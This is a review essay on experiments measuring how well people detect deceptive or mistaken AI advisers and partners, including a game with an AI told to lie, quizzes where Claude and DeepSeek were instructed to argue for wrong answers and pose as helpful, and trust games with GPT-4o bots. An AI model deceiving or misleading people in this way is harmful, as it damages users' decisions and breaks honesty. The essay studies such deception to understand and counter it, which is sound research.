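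These are probably not signs of deception in general. In all three scenarios, the deceptive agent's prompt tells it to divert the conversation if the player asks about the crime, while the truthful agent's prompt tells it to explain anything it leaves out. Such instructions should produce evasive replies and returned questions. The classifier may have learned to recognise an instruction to be evasive, and might do much worse against a model that lied for points without being given one. A test could give the truthful agent an innocent secret and tell it to dodge questions about it.

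### Was the classifier a fair opponent?

Candussio and colleagues treat the 19-point gap between players and the classifier as their central finding. They conclude that signs of deception were available and that players didn't use them. That may well be true, but the classifier had a large advantage. Each version of it learned from about 332 sessions labeled with the correct answer, while players had no training and found out which agent was the liar only after choosing.

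The classifier also had exact counts from finished transcripts. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* objects that a similar method, counting the details in an interview transcript, is impractical for someone who has to decide on the spot. RogueAI players could at least see the conversation on the screen, but few people would think to count question marks.

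The rule about shorter answers more closely matches an untrained player because it needs no weights. But Candussio and colleagues chose it after seeing the data, and its score of 60.8% falls within the players' confidence interval.

In a better comparison, players would be told what to look for. Each agent answered about 2.7 questions per session, so on average the deceptive agent asked roughly one question back per session and the truthful agent a third of one. If these questions were scattered at random, a player who shut off the agent that asked more, and guessed when they tied, would be right about 70% of the time. The rule would be less accurate if the questions were bunched together.

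There is some evidence that people can use such advice. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies of lies told by people. Judges who could use any cue they liked performed at chance, even when they could earn money for accuracy. Judges who rated only how detailed each statement was rated the true ones clearly higher. In one study, interviewers scored 44 people for detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored six or more. They were right 79% of the time, but the study had no unguided comparison group.

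However, the advice has to match how the liar behaves. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, only 23% of observers told to look for detail correctly identified a deceptive interviewee, compared with 43% of those without this advice. Similarly, in RogueAI, advice to trust the longer answer would help much less than advice to watch for returned questions.

Untrained people can also notice evasiveness. The uninstructed raters in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* were highly accurate, and their reasons for judging someone a liar included inconsistency, doubt and vagueness. They could compare two interviews with the same person, while a RogueAI player gets at most four answers from each agent.

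Showing players the classifier's verdict might not close the gap. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged statements with advice from a lie classifier that had an AUC of 0.90, but their own judgments reached only 0.76. AUC is the chance of rating a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth, so guessing would score 0.5. People would have done better by always following the advice.

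### What a forced choice can measure

A RogueAI verdict shows which agent the player found more suspicious, but not whether the player trusted either of them. Players had to keep one agent and shut off the other, even if they thought both were probably lying or found both convincing.

This makes the game a good measure of discrimination. If each agent leaves the player with some evidence of honesty, as in the earlier signal detection example, and the player keeps the agent with more, then:

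share correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The √2 appears because the player compares two uncertain impressions, and their difference varies more than either impression. An accuracy of 56.6% gives a d′ of about 0.24, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.41.

People are about equally poor at judging whether other people are lying. *In their own words* summarises a review of 206 studies by Bond and DePaulo, in which judges correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.20. Judges with that ability would get about 56% right in RogueAI, almost exactly the festival visitors' score. The settings are too different to conclude much from this match, but it doesn't suggest that the deceptive model was unusually hard to catch.

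The judges in Bond and DePaulo's review also tended to believe people, accepting 61% of truths and 53% of lies. RogueAI can't measure this tendency. Ana and Ben from the earlier example, who differed only in their readiness to buy, would both get about 66% right in RogueAI, so their scores wouldn't show the difference between them.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) lists three measures that researchers use: truth bias (the share of messages that a judge calls true), accuracy on truths, and accuracy on lies. A forced choice between two agents fixes truth bias at 50%, because every player keeps one agent and rejects the other. It also makes the two accuracy scores equal, because a player who wrongly shuts off the truthful agent always keeps the deceptive one.

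The same is true of beliefs. A player who knows that exactly one agent is deceptive, and thinks IA-1 has a 70% chance of being honest, must give IA-2 a 30% chance. The average is always 50%, which is the share of agents that are honest. Players can trust the wrong agent, but their average trust in the two can't be too high or too low, so the 56.6% is not evidence of general overtrust or undertrust.

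A forced choice can be biased if players favour one side of the screen. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) recommends signal detection measures over percentage correct when this may happen. In RogueAI, each position also had its own synthetic voice, so some players may have shut off the agent whose voice they liked less. Because roles were random, such preferences would not favour the truthful agent, but they would still pull accuracy towards 50%.

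### Letting players trust both agents

Adding a "trust both" button would not fix this while players know that exactly one agent is deceptive. Suppose, as in the buying game, that keeping an honest agent earns 10 points, keeping a deceptive one loses 15 and shutting one off earns nothing. Keeping both then always loses 5 points, whereas keeping one at random loses only 2.5 on average.

A "shut off both" button would be more useful. Keeping one agent would break even at 60% accuracy, as in the buying game. Festival visitors were right 56.6% of the time, so keeping one would lose them 0.8 points a session on average, and the typical visitor would do better to shut off both.

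"Trust both" is a sensible choice only if the number of liars varies. The software could give each agent an independent 25% chance of being deceptive. About 56% of sessions would then have no liar, 38% would have one and 6% would have two. Keeping an agent without asking it anything would earn 3.75 points on average, so players should keep both agents unless an answer makes them suspicious enough.

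In a second group, the chance of deception could be 75%. Keeping an agent without questioning it would lose 8.75 points on average, so players should shut off both agents unless the answers are very reassuring. Players who knew these rates would show undertrust if they shut off many agents in the first group without good evidence against them, and overtrust if they kept many in the second group without good evidence in their favour. Players would also judge each agent separately, so researchers could calculate both discrimination and acceptance bias.

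Adding points to the original game would achieve less. A player who shuts off the wrong agent always loses an honest agent and keeps a liar, so changing the points for those errors can't change which verdict is best. Points might make players try harder, but Verschuere and colleagues' unguided judges were paid for accuracy and still performed at chance. If players gave a separate verdict on each agent, the points would also determine their best cut-off, as in the buying game.

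Even in the original game, confidence reports would show how much players overtrust or undertrust each agent. The judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) say which of two statements is correct and how confident they are, from 0 to 100. Suppose RogueAI players did the same and were 80% sure on average, but right only 57% of the time. They would be overtrusting the agent they kept by 23 percentage points and undertrusting the one they shut off by the same amount. When the number of liars varies, players would have to give a separate probability that each agent is honest, instead of a single confidence report.

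The experimenter could also let the agents answer each other, so that a truthful agent could point out the other's false claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI debaters on opposite sides or a single AI consultant. They were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after hearing the consultant. The benefit may be smaller in RogueAI because the facts are fictional, so players can't check an agent's alibi against what they already know.

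## Paid quizzes with a misleading or mistaken AI adviser

In a paid quiz, each question has a correct answer and the person can earn money by choosing it, whereas RogueAI players earned nothing for correctly identifying the deceptive agent. An AI adviser argues for one of the options, and the person has to decide whether to accept its answer. The adviser may have been instructed to mislead, or it may just be wrong.

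One such quiz asks whether venison is the name of ox meat (it isn't). To measure how an adviser changes people's answers, an experimenter needs four groups. The first answers alone, which shows what people already know. The second hears an adviser that has the correct information and gives the right answer. The third hears an adviser that has the correct information but argues for the wrong answer. The fourth hears an adviser that argues for the wrong answer because its information is wrong.

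Researchers can use the truthful adviser to distinguish good judgement from rejecting all advice, and the mistaken adviser to test whether lying does more harm than an honest mistake. None of the experiments below had all four groups.

### Claude against paid human persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared quiz-takers who had no adviser, a truthful one or a deceptive one. They recruited 1,242 Americans online, of whom 888 took a quiz of ten two-option questions. Among the quiz-takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some questions tested general knowledge, some paired the right answer with an invented one, and others asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

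For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers didn't see this assignment. They knew only that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

Everyone received £5 for taking part. The 50 most persuasive human persuaders each won another £10, as did the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers with a partner and the 25 most accurate of those who worked alone. For a quiz taker with a partner, the prize was worth 71p on average, or about 7p a question. A prize for the top 7% also gives people who expect to finish in the middle little reason to think hard.

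Claude had no payoff. Its prompt specified which answer to argue for, described lying as part of the game, and instructed it to claim to be helping if anyone asked. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can mislead people when instructed to.

| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
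| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when arguing for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when arguing for the wrong one. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

Averaged over both kinds of advice, accuracy was about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human, so having a partner made almost no difference. But having a partner made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 67 alone, 75 with a human and 79 with Claude.

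### Did the quiz takers trust Claude too much?

Each question has two options, and a coin toss decides which one the adviser argues for, so its recommendation is right half the time. A benchmark receiver who knew this and couldn't judge the arguments would ignore the adviser and agree with it half the time by chance. The quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuader's 59.9% of the time.

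But the quiz takers didn't know about the coin toss. A partner who "may or may not be helpful" could easily be right 80% of the time, and someone who assumed so had good reason to listen. Telling one group about the coin toss would have tested overtrust much more cleanly.

Discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c), calculated with the earlier formulas, show how Claude differed. The table leaves out the forecasting questions because the persuaders didn't know the answers to those either. It includes DeepSeek v3, which Liu and colleagues tested in a follow-up.

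| Partner | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 89.8% | 28.2% | 1.84 | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% | 1.79 | −0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 40.0% | 1.81 | −0.65 |

The quiz takers were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong whether or not it came from a model, but they accepted the models' advice more readily. Most of this ability came from what they already knew. People working alone got roughly 80% of these questions right, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.7, so hearing the adviser's arguments hardly helped the quiz takers judge its advice.

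Liu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the chat logs. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely". Quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used such words often. This analysis was exploratory, and the words may only be correlated with some other feature of how Claude writes.

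The quiz takers also became more careful as they went along. On the first question, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, but this gap shrank by about a point per question. They followed Claude's wrong advice less and less often, but there was no clear change in how often they followed its right advice. They didn't see the correct answers until the end, so they could recognize wrong advice only on questions they already knew something about.

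When quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, their rate of following its later advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Quiz takers who resisted a human in the same way followed later advice as often as before. The difference may have little to do with believing that the partner was an AI, because about half of those with a human partner believed this too and were no more suspicious than the rest.

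The follow-up with DeepSeek v3 had 559 participants and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The model raised participants' accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for the wrong one. It was better than the human persuaders at misleading people, but not reliably better at persuading them of the right answer. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the human persuaders came from the first study.

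Both models date from 2024, so these figures may not hold for current ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that compared models with people and found that models were not consistently more persuasive. The results depended largely on the context.

### Losing accuracy without hearing a lie

Suppose someone working alone gets a share p of questions right. With an adviser, they accept its answer on a share f of the questions, chosen at random, and the adviser is right on a share a. Their accuracy then changes by:

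f(a − p)

If p is 70%, f is 30% and a is 20%, accuracy falls by 15 points, about as much as it fell when Claude argued for the wrong answer. The adviser in this example could be honest, because the formula doesn't depend on why the advice was wrong. A fall in accuracy therefore can't show that anyone lied.

Some of the "truthful" advice in the Claude experiment was unintentionally wrong. For forecasts, the persuaders saw only the trend over the previous two weeks and treated its continuation as the right answer, but the trend did not continue for 4 of the 18 questions.

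The experimenter could supply the missing group by giving the model an answer key with some wrong answers and telling it to be as helpful as possible. The model would then argue for the same wrong answers as the deceptive version, but without being told they were wrong. Any difference between the two groups would show how much harm the deception added.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) studied an AI adviser that makes mistakes but doesn't lie. The liars were contestants on the American game show *To Tell the Truth* in the 1950s, where three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one of them was. Each of the 545 participants read five transcripts from the show and guessed who was telling the truth in each. They then saw the AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own answer or switch. They earned $3 if their final answer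 for one randomly chosen transcript was right.

The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, which had been right on 56% of a larger set of transcripts. The researchers chose transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on one, two or three of the five each participant saw. Half the participants learned this number before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change, disclosed |
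|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When the AI's accuracy was hidden, participants switched to its answer about equally often regardless of how accurate it was. They had no way to tell a good adviser from a bad one, and on average they expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time. Disclosing the accuracy made them switch less often to the answers of the two weaker advisers.

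Disclosure clearly reduced switching to the 20% adviser, which supports Bhattacharya and colleagues' conclusion that it protects people from bad advisers. The evidence that it made those participants more accurate is weaker. The group with the hidden 20% adviser finished with 26% of answers right, compared with 25% for the group with the disclosed one. The first group's accuracy fell only because its initial guesses had been better, apparently by luck.

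The first group expected the AI to be right 60% of the time, which was close to GPT-4's accuracy of 56% on the full set. Their expectation was wrong only for the five transcripts the researchers had picked, so it would also be harsh to say that they had trusted the AI too much.

The participants who knew that the AI was right on one transcript in five had less reason to switch to its choice. If such a participant has made a pure guess and the AI names someone else, the AI's choice has a 20% chance of being right. That leaves 40% for each of the other two contestants, so switching halves the participant's chances. These participants still switched on 14% of transcripts, an average of less than one switch per person. Some may have thought they had found the one transcript the AI got right.

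The costliest mistake in the experiment was undertrust. Participants who knew that their AI was right 60% of the time got 46% of answers right, but would have got 60% right by accepting all its guesses. That cost them about 42 cents each on average. Participants in the experiment estimated their own chance of being right at around 60%, when it was about 35%, so many probably saw little reason to switch to the AI's answer.

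### Paying people to admit that they don't know

These quizzes made everyone give an answer. A person who has no idea may repeat the adviser's answer without trusting it, because they have to choose something. Letting people decline to answer removes that pressure.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. Some participants could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask one. In the second, which used prewritten wrong answers, they declined 44% and 3%.

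The other three experiments added money for half the participants. A correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and declining cost nothing, so answering was worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. The table shows the share of questions that people declined:

| Version | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
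| Reminder before every question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Reminder, with AI advice shown automatically | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

People with an AI were a little more willing to decline questions when money was at stake, but still far less willing than people without an AI. In the version with reminders, people with both an AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right and declined 8%. They therefore lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, whereas they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

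Having money at stake made people more careful about the advice. In the two experiments where they had to ask for it, the average number of requests, out of a possible six, fell from about 5.4 to 4.9 in one and from about 5.3 to 4.5 in the other. In all three experiments, people with an AI also gave more correct answers when money was at stake (17% compared with 10% in the first). Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that an AI would weaken the effect of stakes on how often people declined, but none of the three experiments showed this.

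One of these experiments also asked people how confident they were. Without stakes, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 among people with no AI and 76 among those who could ask an AI, although those with the AI were right far less often. The advice evidently convinced many of them that they were right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. I don't think that follows, because whether delegation is sensible depends on what people could have known about the adviser beforehand. When they tried the questions on three stronger models, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to models like those could reasonably expect good answers. To show overtrust, the experimenter would need to tell participants how often the adviser is right, or give them enough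 feedback to work it out.

### When accepting a weaker adviser makes sense

A person who knows exactly how accurate an adviser is may still accept its answers when it is less accurate than they are, because thinking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) show this with a short derivation in *When Thinking Pays Off*.

Suppose a correct answer earns γ and a wrong one loses β. The adviser is right with probability P_AI, and the person would be right with probability P_H after working out the answer. Doing that takes effort, which the person values at λ. The two choices are then worth, on average:

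Accept: P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β

Solve: P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one loses nothing, and the person would pay 1p to avoid the work. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept any adviser that is right at least 63% of the time. They will make more mistakes, and an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would record overreliance, even though the person may know that the adviser is less accurate than they are.

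The gap shrinks as the stakes rise. If a correct answer earns 60p, the same person should accept advice only from an adviser that is right at least 78% of the time. So if people follow advice less often when a correct answer earns more, their trust in the adviser may not have changed.

Holstein and colleagues suggest paying a bonus, θ, for correct answers that people work out themselves. The bonus exactly offsets the effort when it equals λ/P_H, the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of answering correctly alone. In the example that is 1.25p, which the person would collect 80% of the time.

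In one experiment, 180 people classified distorted photographs with an AI's help and a five-minute limit, under one of three pay schemes. The first group earned 6p for each correct answer. The second earned 3p for each correct answer, plus 3p whenever they solved the image themselves. The third earned 3p for each correct answer, plus 6p for solving an image themselves when the AI wasn't confident. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved results. The bonus available on every image led people to chase the extra money at the expense of accuracy.

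This shows that incentives affect reliance, but not that effort was the original cause of that reliance. A bonus for ignoring the AI should make people ignore it more often even if they had been accepting its answers because they trusted it without question.

Effort explains some of the earlier results better than others. It can't easily explain why quiz takers followed Claude's advice more than human persuaders' advice, because both groups faced the same questions, prizes and time limits. It also doesn't explain why people with an AI stopped saying "I don't know", because declining a question is at least as easy as copying an answer and easier than asking for one.

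In the game-show experiment, participants made their own guesses before they saw the AI's, so switching saved them no work. Asking for people's own answers first is a good way to rule out saving effort as a reason for following the advice, but it may also change how much they rely on it.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, found that the timing of an algorithm's advice matters a great deal. Participants watched contestants on the British game show *Golden Balls* promise to share a prize, and predicted who would steal it. An algorithm flagged a few contestants as very likely to steal or very likely to share. When the flags appeared before the video, they widened the gap between participants' predictions for the two kinds of contestant more than fivefold. When they appeared afterwards, the effect was much weaker and participants'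 accuracy did not reliably improve.

A quiz that asks for people's own answers first may therefore underestimate how much they would rely on an adviser that answers first, as a chatbot or search summary usually does. An experimenter who gives the advice first can distinguish trust from a wish to save effort by varying the stakes and paying people for accurate estimates of how often the adviser is right. If people accept fewer of its answers when the stakes are higher but their estimates stay the same, they were probably saving effort. If their estimates are well above the adviser's known accuracy, they trust it too much, whether or not they were also saving effort.

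## Staking points on an AI partner: trust games and partner selection

In a trust game, a person sends some of their points to an AI partner, which decides how many to give back, whereas a quiz adviser can only recommend an answer. Trust here means the return the person expects, and reliance means the number of points they send.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) used a typical version of the trust game. A person starts with 100 points and sends any number of them to an AI. The experimenter triples the points sent, and the AI decides how many of the tripled points to return.

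Someone who sends 40 points keeps 60 and gives the AI 120. If the AI returns half, the person finishes with 120 points. If it returns nothing, they finish with 60. When the AI returns a share s of what it receives, the person's total is:

100 + x(3s − 1)

Sending points increases a player's average winnings if s is more than one-third, and each extra point sent then adds the same amount. A benchmark player who cares only about average winnings, and expects the same share back whatever they send, should therefore send all 100 points or none. A person's expected average return can't by itself explain why they sent 40.

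### Why people might send less to a machine

One reason is caution. Suppose the partner has a 70% chance of returning half the tripled points and a 30% chance of keeping everything. Sending 100 points then yields 105 on average, but nearly one time in three the person gets nothing back. Two people can agree on these odds and still choose differently because one dislikes gambling.

Another is generosity. Tripling creates new points, and some people are happy for a human partner to have them. Suppose someone values a human partner's point at a fifth of one of their own. They should send points to a human who will return more than one-sixth of the tripled amount. If they see no value in a machine having points, they should send points to an AI only if it will return more than one-third. If they expect either partner to return a quarter, they will send everything to the human and nothing to the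 AI, even though they trust both equally.

People also have to guess the AI's goal. One person may assume that an AI has no use for points and will return them, while another may assume that its developers told it to win. Someone who sends nothing because they assume the AI is playing to win could be reasoning well from a false premise.

An experimenter can separate these motives with a few extra measurements. The most direct is to ask people how much they expect back and pay them for accuracy. To measure caution, the experimenter can offer a gamble with the same odds and no partner. Johnson and Obradovich (2022), in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, used a similar control when an OpenAI language model decided whether to trust a human. With no partner involved, the model consistently chose a certain option over an uncertain one, so a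 taste for gambling can't explain why it trusted people.

To measure generosity, the experimenter can run a version in which the partner can't return anything, so whatever people send is a gift. The experimenter can also pay the AI's points to a real person. To inform people about the AI's values, the experimenter can tell them what instructions it has.

### Choosing between people and bots

When people choose between two partners, they risk the same number of points on either, which avoids part of the problem. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues ran two such experiments with 675 people in total (*Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*).

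In each round, a person called the selector has 10 points and meets two candidates. The selector can invest all 10 points in one candidate or keep them. The chosen candidate receives 30 points and returns between 0 and 30 of them. Candidates set this amount before they know whether they were chosen. The selector gains by investing if the return is more than 10 points.

Before choosing, the selector can send each candidate a question, such as how much they plan to return, and read the replies. After choosing, the selector estimates what each candidate will return. The software then reveals all three players' decisions, so the selector learns what the rejected candidate would have returned. In the Confidence Game, by contrast, the user gets no evidence about an agent she refuses to hire.

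Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In some groups all the candidates were human, and in others five were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bots' prompts explained the rules and gave each bot a personality, but didn't suggest a strategy. They had no memory of earlier rounds. The software formed new trios every round, so selectors could learn about candidates in general but not build a relationship with any one of them.

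In the first experiment, nobody told the players that bots might be present. Jiang and colleagues analysed each player's first nine rounds:

| | All candidates human | Half of candidates bots |
|---|---|---|
| Average return from humans | 12.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Average return from bots | – | 19.1 points |
| Rounds in which selectors invested | 93% | 86% |
| Share of investments that went to humans | – | 53% |
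| Choices that were not the best available | 32% | 43% |

Bots returned nearly 8 points more than humans, but selectors chose the two about equally often. Selectors could have told them apart by the length of their replies, which averaged 120 characters for bots and 48 for humans. A selector who always invested in whoever wrote more would probably have picked mostly bots.

### Why humans got the credit for the bots' generosity

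Selectors' estimates show why they missed this. In the groups with bots, they expected bots to return 13.7 points on average, which was 5.4 too few. Their estimates for the human candidates were roughly accurate at first but ended up 4 points too high. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors had credited humans with the bots' good behaviour.

Selectors saw some candidates return 19 points and others 11, but had no reason to think there were two kinds of player. Each generous return therefore raised their expectations of all candidates.

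Someone who can't tell bots from humans should expect the same return from both, and the best estimate would be the average across all candidates, about 15.2 points. By that standard, selectors were slightly too pessimistic about candidates in general, but their bigger problem was failing to work out which candidates deserved more trust.

Misattribution also explains only part of the change over time. Between the first and last rounds, the return selectors expected from humans rose from 11.8 to 13.7 points, while the actual return fell from 12.9 to 9.7. More than half of the increase in error therefore came from humans returning less.

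Jiang and colleagues also tested whether selectors avoided bots that they expected to be generous. When a selector expected one candidate to return one more point than the other, the odds of choosing that candidate rose by about 38%. After accounting for these expectations, the study found no detectable difference between choices of bots and humans. This suggests that selectors didn't dislike the way bots wrote, but it can't show that they had no prejudice against AI, because they didn't know that any candidates were bots.

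### What happened when labels revealed the bots

The second experiment tested disclosure. All players knew that some candidates might be bots, but only half of the groups saw an icon identifying each candidate as a human or a bot. Everyone played ten rounds.

Without the icons, selectors again split their investments evenly between humans and bots. With the icons, they favored humans at first, with 59% of their investments going to humans in the first two rounds, but this fell to 42% in the last five. The icons also reduced the average gap between selectors' actual and maximum possible earnings from 3.9 points a round to 2.7.

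If these percentages cover every investment, they understate how much selectors came to prefer bots, because random matching gives a selector a choice between a human and a bot in only 56% of rounds. If 42% of all investments went to humans, selectors would have chosen the human in roughly 36% of the rounds that offered both.

The icons let selectors keep track of bots and humans separately. By the final round, they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. They still underestimated the bots by about 1.8 points, and the icons did not reliably correct their overestimates of humans.

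In the first round, selectors had no evidence of how generous the bots would be, so it would be harsh to call their avoidance of these unfamiliar machines undertrust. By the last rounds, they had seen well over a dozen labeled returns, so passing over a bot for a human was harder to justify.

The labels worked because the bots behaved alike. If half the bots returned 19 points and half returned nothing, the average return would be 9.5, slightly less than the 10 points a selector could keep. A selector who had only the label should then refuse every bot. The generous bots would lose out because of the others' behaviour, just as the humans in Jiang and colleagues' experiment benefited from the bots' behaviour. An "AI" label is therefore much less useful when some AI agents are deceptive, and selectors would need individual track records, or clues in the replies, to choose well.

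### When ChatGPT decides for another person

The early avoidance of bots matches the results of a larger experiment in which people had no chance to learn. For *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five games, and the rest tried to tell human decisions from AI ones. ChatGPT made some decisions on behalf of human players, who received the resulting payoffs, so a sender's generosity could still benefit a real person.

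In this trust game, both players started with 5 units of game money. The sender could send 2 units or nothing. The experimenter tripled the 2 units to 6, and the receiver decided how many of the 6 to return. Sending was worthwhile if the receiver returned at least 2 units on average.

When senders knew that another person would decide what to return, 74% sent the money, compared with 62% when they knew that ChatGPT would decide. When they didn't know who would decide, they behaved much as they did towards a human, even though they expected many people to delegate their decisions to ChatGPT. When players could delegate secretly, they handed ChatGPT an average of 41% of their decisions.

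Some of the 12-point gap may have nothing to do with trust. Dvorak and colleagues also had participants play as receivers, who returned an average of 2.55 units when a person had decided to send them money and 2.35 when ChatGPT had decided for that person. Returning money requires no trust, because the game ends there. Participants were a little less kind when a machine had made the other player's decision, and they may have acted on the same feeling as senders. They also reported caring less about equality when ChatGPT was deciding, although a person still received the money.

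To tell whether people who send less to an AI undertrust it, we need to know what the AI would have returned and what the senders could have known about it. Dvorak and colleagues report that ChatGPT showed "little trustworthiness" as a receiver in this experiment and that senders' average earnings fell when it randomly took over decisions, so people were right to trust it less than a human.

Even 62% may have been too high. If ChatGPT returned less than 2 units on average, a sender who knew this and cared only about their own earnings should never have sent anything. If it returned slightly more, refusing to send was a mistake, but it reduced the sender's expected earnings only slightly. Comparing how people treat ChatGPT with how they treat humans can't show which was the case.

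The senders also didn't know how ChatGPT played. They saw examples of its answers to unrelated tasks and got no feedback between games, so their guesses depended on what they had heard about ChatGPT, which fewer than half had used before. This experiment used a version from January 2023, while Jiang and colleagues' generous bots used a model from May 2024. Wariness towards AI was a good guess about the earlier model but not about the later one.

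### Telling people that the AI wants points

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mainly tested whether a more humanlike chatbot would attract more trust. To make clear what the AI valued, they told participants that it was motivated to maximise its own points, but that how it made decisions was unknown.

The 2,400 participants came from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each person first chatted with GPT-4o for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a human name and emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally and expressed warmth. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and used a factual tone. Participants then played the 100-point trust game with the chatbot.

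People rated the most humanlike version of the chatbot about 0.4 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale and sent it more messages, but they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to both versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues take this as evidence that humanlike design did not cause overtrust in these ordinary conversations. The result shows that the design added little or nothing to people's trust, but not that people trusted either chatbot appropriately. A selfish player in a one-off game keeps everything, so anyone who fully believed the description of the AI's motive and wanted only to earn points should have sent nothing. By that reasoning, if people sent 50 points to each version, they would have overtrusted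 both equally. If the AI returned half of what it received, people who sent nothing earned less than they could have, but their choice was sensible given what the experimenters had told them.

The lack of an effect also makes sense because participants were right to ignore the chatbot's manner. Its pleasantness in a conversation about cooking gave them no evidence of what it would do with their points. A fairer test of whether warmth misleads people would have the chatbot discuss the game and make promises about it.

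### Promises that ChatGPT wrote

*Trust in times of AI* (Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues, 2023) studied promises that ChatGPT wrote for a trust game between humans. The 1,082 participants formed 541 pairs. Player A could stay out, which paid both players £1.25, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either keep £3.50 and leave A with nothing, or take £2.50 and roll a die that gave A a five-in-six chance of £3 and otherwise nothing. Because of the die, a player A who got nothing couldn't be sure that B had cheated.

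Rolling was worth £2.50 to A on average, so A would gain on average by trusting B if B was more than 50% likely to roll. One set of pairs played without messages. In a second set, B could write a message to A. In a third, B could either write a message or pick one of five promises written by ChatGPT. Many people in an earlier test had mistaken these promises for human writing. Everyone in the third set knew that the promises were available.

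| What A received | A trusted B | B rolled |
|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | 42% | 46% |
| Promise, with no ChatGPT option | 62% | 79% |
| Promise by ChatGPT | 57% | 78% |
| No message, although B had the ChatGPT option | 28% | 66% |

People kept promises written by ChatGPT as often as they kept their own, and less trustworthy players were no more likely to use them. Bogliacino and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought breaking a machine's promise would cause less guilt. The ready-made messages also raised the share of Bs who made a promise from 56% to 82%. However, promises were slightly less persuasive, and overall trust was 51% with the ChatGPT option and 56% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

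Unlike the others, this experiment reports both how often Bs rolled and what As believed. After receiving a promise, As in the ChatGPT group thought on average that 57% of Bs would roll. About 78% did, so the As trusted these promises too little. Those who stayed out after a ChatGPT promise gave up about 71p on average.

But most of this undertrust had nothing to do with AI. When ChatGPT wasn't available, A players expected 63% of B players to roll after a promise, and 79% did, so they were about 16 percentage points too pessimistic. When a promise might have come from ChatGPT, they were 21 points too pessimistic. Only the 5-point difference could be due to the AI, and the evidence for even that is weak (p = 0.058 for the difference in beliefs).

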